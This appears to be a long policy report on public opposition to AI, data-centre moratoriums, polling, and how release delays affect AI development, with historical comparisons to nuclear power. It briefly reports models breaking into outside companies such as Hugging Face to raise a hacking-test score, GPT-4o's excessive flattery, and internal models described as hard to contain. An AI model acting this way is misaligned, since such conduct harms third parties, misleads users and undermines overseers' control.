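These people want different things, but one limit can serve them all, even if they disagree about what should happen instead. A halt to new data centres would spare the family the noise, and if it slowed AI, it might also keep the driver in work for longer.

A shared sense of unfairness helps unite opponents of data centres. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, who said rural Texans had noticed that "the same people who are closing our schools" were giving billions to data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes how people angry about electricity bills and pollution joined a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years.

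But AI companies and governments can split such a coalition, because each group in it would probably settle for much less than a general slowdown.

| Group | Complaint | Remedy that leaves frontier development alone |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Lost jobs or lower pay | Reserve some tasks for people, or compensate those who lose work |
| Parents | Chatbots that harm children | Age checks and filters |
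| Artists | Unpaid use of their work | Licence fees |
| Neighbours of data centres | Bills, water use and noise | Make developers pay for power lines, or build elsewhere |

In April 2026 Maine's legislature approved an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 megawatts. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment for data centres, complains in *Where the compute goes when the moratorium lands (part 1)* that towns reject projects even when developers promise to recycle their cooling water and cap their water use. Some residents may not believe the promises, or may object to more than the water use.

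People who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether to join such coalitions. In the comments on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), one reader argued for alliances with anyone who wants similar policies, whatever their reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, replied to another reader that the policies then under discussion could easily lead to a "selective pause" that spared the largest companies. Rules on jobs and child safety have so far provided little evidence against his concern.

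### What Americans tell pollsters

In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought it was too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* and YouGov (2026) found similar majorities. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, in *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, and Ipsos, in *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, were among the pollsters that asked about AI's effects.

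| Survey in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew, February | Pace at which AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov, early May | Pace at which AI is advancing | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| Pew, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
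| Annenberg | AI's effect on the US over the next decade | 42% negative, 17% positive |
| Ipsos | AI's impact on society today | 35% negative, 10% positive, most others mixed |

In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and published the result as *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. But the wording of the question affects how strong the opposition looks. When Ipsos let people call AI's impact mixed, a majority did. Many people who think AI is moving too fast are therefore probably ambivalent about it rather than hostile.

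Public concern about AI has grown since 2021, when 37 percent of people surveyed by Pew Research Center said they were more concerned than excited about it. That share has been at least 50 percent every year since 2023.

It is harder to say which harm people fear most, because someone can expect AI to cut jobs in general and still worry more about their electricity bill. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten respondents expect AI to cut jobs, and a survey by Bentley University and Gallup put the figure at nearly eight in ten, according to Semafor. But when a Politico poll asked for people's biggest concern, only 21 percent chose job loss, behind higher electricity costs (29 percent) and blackouts (24 percent), according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*.

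In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten respondents also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump has nevertheless opposed slowing AI down because China might gain an advantage.

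### From opinions to votes

People give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. The Politico poll included a better test, which was whether people change their minds when money is involved. At first, 37 percent of respondents supported a new data centre in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent at $50. Opposition based on higher bills could also fade if developers paid the extra cost.

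A voter who wants slower AI has no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job.

On 3 November 2026, voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses, among other measures. Nine of the 40 results were advisory. The places that voted are also an unusual sample, because someone there had cared enough to put the question on the ballot. But *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71 percent of people in Ohio, where 21 of the contests took place, favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

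Elections for office are harder to interpret. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", but Democrats gained seats across the country that day, so he might have won anyway. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections, although several losing candidates had blamed their defeats on their support for data centres. Politicians who believe that explanation will be careful about supporting them, whether or not it is correct.

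### Protecting occupations

*Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI*, a LessWrong post published soon after ChatGPT appeared, predicted that lawyers, doctors and other professionals would use their influence to defend their jobs. It forecast bans on AI in certain professions, stricter occupational licensing and liability for developers. It argued that these rules would be badly designed but would slow research as well as deployment.

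One reader replied that small groups with a lot to lose often defeat large groups with a little to gain, but that AI would benefit nearly everyone, including many of the people whose jobs it threatened. The reader added that technology companies could block a new federal law by winning over any one of the Senate, the House, the president, the courts or the bureaucracy. The post's author answered that agencies could stretch their existing powers, as one did when it halted evictions during the COVID pandemic. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that agencies will do this for AI, though the motive was concern about hacking rather than professionals' jobs.

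Efforts to protect jobs have produced much narrower rules than the post predicted. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy, but let licensed therapists use them for administrative work. California's legislature passed a bill in 2023 that would have required a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Unions have won more through contracts. After Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, studios agreed not to force them to use AI. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won a contract that rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. Like the Illinois law, these contracts limit only where employers may use a technology, and they are not government restrictions.

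### Child safety and chatbots

Parents have had more success with legislators. In 2024 a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and other families followed. The company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, they must take measures to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the child every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Governor Newsom signed the law but vetoed a stricter bill, which would have barred operators from offering children any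 companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, because he feared that it could amount to a total ban for minors.

A company can comply with SB 243 by changing its product, for example by adding filters and reminders, and still train larger models. Those changes may satisfy many parents, who would then have less reason to join a campaign against AI in general.

Child safety also has unusual political protection. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump criticised Colorado's discrimination rules but told officials to exempt child-safety laws from their proposal for overriding the states. He made a similar exception for most state rules on data-centre infrastructure.

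### Which data-centre limits passed

Limits on data centres are the only restriction from public opposition that affects an input to AI training. On 14 July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on new data centres. Governor Hochul's order applies for up to a year to data centres that need more than 50 MW, while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill with a 20 MW threshold, according to the North Dakota Legislature, which also counted moratorium bills in 15 states.

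Texas followed on 3 August, when Governor Greg Abbott paused new data-centre connections to the state's main grid until its operator completed an audit. The operator aimed to finish by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). Abbott's election opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium in July. Hinojosa won on 3 November, and about two weeks later state regulators resumed their reviews of environmental permits for data centres, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

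| Place | Limit adopted in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | No new data centres above 50 MW | Up to 1 year |
| Texas | No new grid connections during an audit | Planned to last until about December |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | No new construction | 18 months |
| Superior, Wisconsin | Moratorium | 1 year |
| Harpersville, Alabama | Moratorium | 6 months |
| Independence County, Arkansas | Moratorium | Through 2031 |

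By August, more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions on data centres, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found that most of the local moratoriums were meant to give officials time to write standards. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*.

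### How much computing power they blocked

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. Data Center Watch counted another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites a different tracker, Relae, which found 16 projects worth $64 billion that had stopped altogether. Local governments formally rejected seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five. Relae's figure leaves out projects that were only delayed, so the lower count doesn't mean that opposition weakened.

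Dollars are a poor measure of computing power. Very roughly, an AI data centre that draws one gigawatt costs $12 billion without its chips and $50 billion with them. Relae's $64 billion could therefore represent anything from one to five gigawatts.

The figures for Texas are much larger but less reliable. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). But developers had asked to connect an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than half of peak electricity demand in the entire United States, so most of these projects will probably never be built. SemiAnalysis warns that new developers often announce enormous sites before ordering essential equipment, and that a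 data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery. A moratorium passed in 2026 may therefore have its main effect around 2030.

Local opposition is only one of several causes of delay. In February the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data-centre capacity due in 2026 might be late, but Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* attributes this to power and permits as well as local resistance. In May, Fortune (2026) put the blocked projects at 8 to 20 percent of one year's capital spending by the largest data-centre companies, and cited the rating agency Moody's, which considered chip shortages the more acute problem. If so, blocking one data centre may have little effect on total computing power, because the scarce chips can go into another.

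### Do the projects move?

Iceotope argues that capital "relocates" when a town refuses a project. This is plausible, especially for training clusters, which don't have to be near their users. But Iceotope has a commercial interest in continued construction, and no tracker appears to have recorded whether rejected projects were built elsewhere.

Local officials expect projects to move. Superior passed its moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville acted after developers approached nearby towns, although nobody had proposed anything in Harpersville itself. Each moratorium can therefore prompt another next door, and developers may have to search further away each time. The search takes time even if it succeeds. A BloombergNEF analyst told Latitude Media that capacity had grown significantly but that delays were cancelling out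 efforts to build faster.

The size limits also leave room for serious training. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, a 50 MW site can run some 35,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, in less than three months:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{35{,}700 \times 0.4 \times 9.89\times10^{14}} \approx 7.1\times10^{6}\text{ seconds} \approx 82\text{ days}$$

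New York's moratorium would slow frontier AI only if enough other places adopted moratoriums to reduce the growth of total computing power. According to Uko (2026), in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, that had not happened by September, when investment was still rising. A national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats urged in November, would stop companies from relocating within the United States, but they could still build abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are doing in Abu Dhabi.

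### Could protecting jobs speed up research?

Some people who want to slow frontier AI worry that protecting jobs will speed it up. An AI company divides its chips and engineers between serving customers and developing better models. If a law keeps AI out of clinics or courtrooms, the company has fewer customers and can move more chips and engineers to research. The public would lose useful services, and powerful models might arrive sooner.

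This is most plausible in the short run, when a company has already paid for its chips and would rather use them than leave them idle. Over several years, lost revenue would leave it with less money for the next generation of chips. Existing occupational rules are too narrow for either effect to be large. A ban on AI therapy in one state, for example, frees very few chips and costs a frontier developer very little.

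Political support may matter more to the AI industry than revenue. An industry that people associate with job losses will find it harder to win permits and tax breaks for its data centres, whether people objected first to the job losses or to the data centres. Texas may soon provide a test, because James Talarico, who won a Texas Senate seat in November, has called for ending the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres. The exemption is on course to cost Texas about $3.3 billion, according to the research group Good Jobs First.

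## How a delayed release does or does not slow development

In June and July 2026 the US government kept Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 18 days and limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small group for 12 days. Both models already existed, so the delays could only slow the development of later ones. A delayed release may do this if the developer loses money, user feedback, staff time or legal certainty, or if outside researchers whose work the developer would have used lose access to the model. But the developer can meanwhile use the finished model for its own research, and run that research on chips that would have served customers.

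### What a six-week delay cost Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed a stage of development before release, postponing pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. The delay was voluntary, and chief executive Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

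The AI Futures Project was less impressed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the Project's model the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The share of the delay that passes through is therefore

$$\frac{2}{42} \approx 5\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{3}{42} \approx 7\%$$

This estimate assumes that one pre-training run starts six weeks late while all other research continues. It covers when dangerous capabilities arrive rather than when Anthropic's next model does. It doesn't include the effect of Anthropic moving more than 100 technical employees from work on training and running models to projects such as alignment, which Rojas (2026) describes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

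The delay slows development only a little because researchers keep looking for better training methods, and they can test them on chips that the big run would have occupied. When pre-training starts in January, it uses better methods than it would have in November. The company can also keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that this kind of training probably gave higher returns at the margin than more pre-training.

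What the company does lose is six weeks of help from the new model. A simple calculation, which is not the Project's own, shows how much that help would have to be worth. If the new model would make research faster by a fraction *g*, and it arrives *D* days late, the work falls behind by

$$\text{delay} = D \times \frac{g}{1+g}$$

With *D* = 42, a delay of two to three days implies that *g* is between 5 and 8 percent. If the next model made research 50 percent faster, the same 42-day postponement would delay development by 14 days.

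Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Another reason for caution is that AI seems to be helping with research more than the model predicted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the Project concedes that even its most aggressive forecast from less than three months earlier put the chance of the speed-up it now infers at under 4 percent.

The Project's model gives much larger delays for a rule on internal use. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

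| Measure | How often it applies | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of pre-training | Once | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before internal research use | Every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work, 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Every new model | 126 days for superintelligence |
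| 60- to 90-day wait | Every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

Gould and Bostock consider even 126 days disappointing, since Amodei had hoped that slowing down might buy a year or two. They explain that research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Still, the delay is twice as long as the wait. Each model helps to build the next, so a repeated wait lowers the rate of progress. Suppose that AI does all the research and works at a speed proportional to the ability of the models in use. With a wait of τ months, ability then grows at a rate *r* that satisfies

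$$r = k\,e^{-r\tau}$$

where *k* is the growth rate without the wait. If ability would otherwise double every six months, a two-month wait stretches each doubling to about 7.3 months. Three doublings take almost 22 months instead of 18. The numbers are invented, but they show why a modest rule on internal use can achieve more than a long one-off delay.

A release rule that does not restrict internal use gets none of this benefit. Even if development slipped by 5 to 7 percent of the length of the delay, as with Anthropic's postponement, the 18-day shutdown would have set development back by about a day and the 12-day delay by less. The true figures could easily be smaller, because Anthropic's postponement delayed training itself.

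### Lost sales and nervous lenders

Money is the most obvious link between releasing one model and training the next. Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current sales projected over a year, grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026 to over $47 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). At that rate, 18 days of sales come to about $2.3 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year.

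In the worst case, every customer would have stopped paying for the whole of the June shutdown, and Anthropic would have taken the entire loss out of its computing budget. That would have cut the year's budget by about 6 percent. Because the budget quadruples every year, the cut would have set its growth back by about 16 days. The real loss was surely a small part of this, because Anthropic could still sell every model except the two covered by the order.

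Anthropic also pays for much of its computing power with borrowed money. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind one Anthropic expansion. About $34.5 billion of it is for Google-designed AI chips that Anthropic leases for five years, and about $15.2 billion is for five data centres. Lenders agreed to much of this debt before the company's revenue jumped. Anthropic owes the lease payments whether or not officials approve its next model, so it has no reason to give up the chips over a few weeks' delay.

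Regulation could still make lenders more cautious. Epoch AI lists it, along with technology and competition, among the changes that a young company has not yet shown it can survive. Broadcom, a chip company that profits when developers install more of these systems, has promised to cover most of any loss on $30 billion of the chip debt, and lenders accept 5.75 percent interest on most of that part. They want 8.5 percent on the other $4.5 billion, partly because it has no such promise and partly because they would be repaid last. If fear of release rules added a percentage point to the interest on all the chip debt, it would cost about $345 million a year, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's computing budget. Investors don't seem to have been scared off so far, since Anthropic went public five months after the shutdown.

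OpenAI relies on investors for about half of its costs. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). With losses already this large, it can absorb two weeks of poor sales. But it needs investors to believe that sales will eventually cover its costs, so it is more vulnerable to a rule that might last for years.

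### User feedback, staff time and legal uncertainty

Users find faults that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the episode, says that the company's main tests had looked good and that an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. Public feedback helps make a product pleasant and reliable, but training on it can make a model worse.

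A release delay cuts off only part of this feedback. Customers keep using older models, and a restricted launch like GPT-5.6's still brings reports from selected partners. The skills that matter most for AI research also depend less on feedback from the public. As Kaplan explains, reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and a computer can often check whether code works or an answer is right. A developer can therefore produce much of this training signal itself.

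Compliance takes up staff time even when nobody delays a release. A formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives a rough idea of the cost. In it the speed of progress in training methods, *S*, depends on research labour *L* and on the computing power available for research, *E*:

$$S \propto L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

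If a rule occupied a tenth of a developer's research staff full-time, the rest would work at 0.9^0.55, or about 94 percent, of the former speed and be about three weeks behind after a year. A typical release rule would probably occupy a far smaller share of researchers, because lawyers and safety testers can do most of the work.

Safety testing also used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If new duties doubled this share by taking computing from other research, the formula implies that progress would slow by about 3 percent, or 11 days over a year. If the duties were permanent, they would eventually slow development more than a single delay of two or three weeks.

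Legal uncertainty could in principle matter more, because it might change what developers decide to train. After June 2026 no company could be sure which abilities would lead to an order. A developer might respond by making its models worse at hacking, but a model that is good at writing software is usually good at finding faults in it too, and programmers are among the industry's best customers. It would be cheaper to train the capable model anyway, then add filters or sell it to fewer people, as companies have mostly done. Anthropic has voluntarily paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

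Liability has a similar effect. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants companies to remain responsible for harm caused by carelessness even if they have complied with AI legislation. A developer that passed a government review could then still be sued. This gives it a reason to be careful about its customers, but it may see less legal risk in keeping a model inside the company.

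In July 2026 a security incident, rather than a release rule, interrupted training at OpenAI. During a test of hacking ability, the company's models broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, to improve their score. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because the danger arose during internal testing, limits on customers would not have affected the company's reason to pause.

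### Researchers outside the companies

University scientists, independent testers and government institutes also lose access when a developer withholds a model. They can't look for its weaknesses or repeat the developer's safety tests, and they have to use an older model to help with their own research. This probably harms safety research more than development, because outsiders do much of the independent checking but little of the work on a company's next model.

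Academics and other companies do contribute training methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the computing power each had needed. Barnett concluded that a cap on computing power alone was unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically, because about half of the methods would have been possible with only eight H100 chips. Small teams can evidently produce useful ideas, and did so before AI could do much of the research for them, so a few weeks without the newest model would not stop them.

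A delayed release can slow rival developers more than the company that made the model. Rivals that use distillation train their own models on the new model's answers, which they can't collect until they have access. An order delaying an American company's release may therefore hold back a Chinese competitor while the American company continues its own work.

### What drives progress inside the companies

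Whether internal use makes up for lost customers depends on how much AI now contributes to AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which fits the arithmetic, since

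$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

These are judgements more than measurements. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers. Anthropic itself says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

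Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong reason to buy more chips. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the speed of progress, and the extra computing power accounts for 45 percent of that gain. Adjusting for this brings AI's share below half. On this view, a limit on research computing would slow progress more than METR's figure implies.

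Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless much changed in that month or Kavukcuoglu was counting help that the company's index doesn't show.

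Kaplan writes that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to discover those algorithms. The companies disagree about how much AI itself contributes, but they attribute progress to computing power, better algorithms and research effort. A developer keeps all of these during a release delay, except any computing power it can no longer afford.

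The June order against Anthropic was a partial exception because it interrupted some internal use, barring the company's foreign employees from the two models for two weeks. If AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, the interruption may have slowed development more than the lost sales did.

A release delay, like a rule that protects jobs, can even free some computing power for research. Take a company that divides its chips equally between customers and research, and suppose that a delay leaves a tenth of the customers' chips idle. If the company moves them to research, Greenblatt's formula gives

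$$1.1^{0.45} \approx 1.04$$

so research runs about 4 percent faster. Over 18 days the company gains most of a day, which is about as much as the delay might cost it through other channels. In practice it might not manage to move the chips so quickly, and some of them may be in the wrong place or badly suited to experiments. But for a delay of two or three weeks, even the direction of the effect on development is uncertain.

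### When a release rule would slow development

To slow development substantially, a rule would have to stop sales from growing for a year or more. Sales drive spending over periods that long because more revenue means more money for computing power, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026.

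Consider a developer like OpenAI, whose spending on computing roughly triples each year, and assume that customers pay for half of it. If a rule froze sales while investors still tripled their half, total spending would double instead of tripling. The growth rate would fall to

$$\frac{\log 2}{\log 3} \approx 0.63$$

of its former level. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, the growth of capability falls in the same proportion as the growth of computing power. After a year the developer would be more than four months behind. If investors stopped increasing their half as well, which seems likely once they could see no growing sales to repay them, spending would not grow at all. The effect would take time to appear because the company would still have the chips it had already leased. Long delays are dangerous for any industry that has to spend heavily before it earns, as nuclear power's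 rising costs showed.

The rule would also have to cover all the leading developers. According to Amodei's essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), American models rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. If officials held back only one American company, another would take its customers and reach the same capability within a few months.

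Even if a developer went bankrupt, most of its chips would stay in use. If Anthropic stopped paying its lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, which another company could then use for training. There would be many potential buyers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half.

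Finally, a delayed release would slow development only if the developers depended on selling their models. Anthropic and OpenAI do, at least in the long run, but Google and Meta can pay for AI research with advertising revenue. A long and universal ban on new releases would therefore weaken the specialised AI companies first. It might leave frontier development to a few large corporations with other income, or to a government that paid for models and kept them for itself.

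### A wider gap between internal and public models

If a rule delays releases but not research, a company's best internal models pull further ahead of those that anyone else can use. Faster progress widens this gap. At twice the historical pace, a three-month delay leaves the public behind by what used to be six months of progress.

The gap between internal and public models already seems large. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe that their company can release its strongest models safely, and some are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

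For an official worried about hackers or terrorists, a wider gap between a company's internal models and its public ones is largely the purpose of the rule, because it gives defenders time to prepare. But the most capable systems then work on their own successors where few outsiders can inspect the work, while voters and legislators judge AI by products that are months out of date. The company also gains an advantage over everyone who has to use the older models.

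Several proposals would therefore extend the rules to internal use. Amodei wants the government's power to block releases to also cover internal training and deployment. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme. Before using a new version of a model internally, a developer would have to send an independent auditor a digital fingerprint of its exact weights. For a fixed period, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later, the developer could use that version only for safety testing.

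The scheme would let the developer keep training the same model during the wait. If training had to stop too, better methods would accumulate, and developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

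## Earlier technologies held back by safety, ethical and security concerns

Officials have so far delayed the release of AI models by days or weeks. Governments, scientists and protesters have held back other technologies for much longer, and some of those restraints slowed development as well as use.

| Technology | Motive | Instrument | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the US | Accidents and radiation | Safety licensing | Since the 1970s | Two reactors authorised since 1978 are in operation, against 133 completed from the years before |
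| Genetically modified crops in the EU | Consumer and environmental concern | Refusal to approve | 1998 to 2004 for all new crops, and mostly still in force for planting | Field trials fell by almost 80% |
| Recombinant DNA | Escape of altered microbes | Scientists' voluntary pause | July 1974 to February 1975 | Some experiments started months late |
| Dangerous pathogen research in the US | Laboratory accidents and misuse | Pause in federal funding | October 2014 to December 2017 | 21 projects stopped, of which 10 later got exemptions |
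| Encryption | Spying on foreign messages | Export licences | 1950s to 2000 | Weaker American software abroad, and many foreign competitors |
| Geoengineering | Unknown side effects | Scientists' norms and protest | Decades | Almost no outdoor experiments |

### Nuclear power

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear plants would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000. Their share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s, as Jeffrey Heninger points out in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. Heninger worked on the research group's "technological temptations" project, which studies cases where people held back from a technology despite a strong incentive to pursue it.

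The Commission had been close to the industry it supervised. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes the Commission's alliance with electric utilities and a congressional committee. New campaign groups and ambitious politicians broke up this alliance in the 1970s, and stricter licensing followed. Accidents then hardened opposition in several countries. Three Mile Island did so in the United States in 1979. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, after Fukushima.

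Costs normally fall as an industry gains experience. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the share by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If *C* is the cost per kilowatt and *x* the total capacity built so far, then

$$C \propto x^{-b}, \qquad \text{learning rate} = 1-2^{-b}$$

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, puts the American rate at 23 percent until about 1967 and minus 94 percent afterwards. Each doubling of world capacity first cut American costs by almost a quarter and later almost doubled them. Cumulative capacity grew from 32 gigawatts in 1967 to 497 in 2015, which is nearly four doublings. At the early rate, costs would have fallen to about a third of their 1967 level:

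$$0.77^{4} \approx 0.35$$

Lang's own estimate is $349 per kilowatt, roughly a tenth of the actual cost.

That estimate extrapolates far from a short early trend. Lang's data come from a study of 349 reactors in seven countries, summarised in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that the earliest reactors were small demonstration plants, whose falling costs reveal little about the much larger ones built after 1970.

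Nobody disputes that costs later rose. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity. Even plants of the same standard design became more expensive, and in three out of four designs the first plant was the cheapest.

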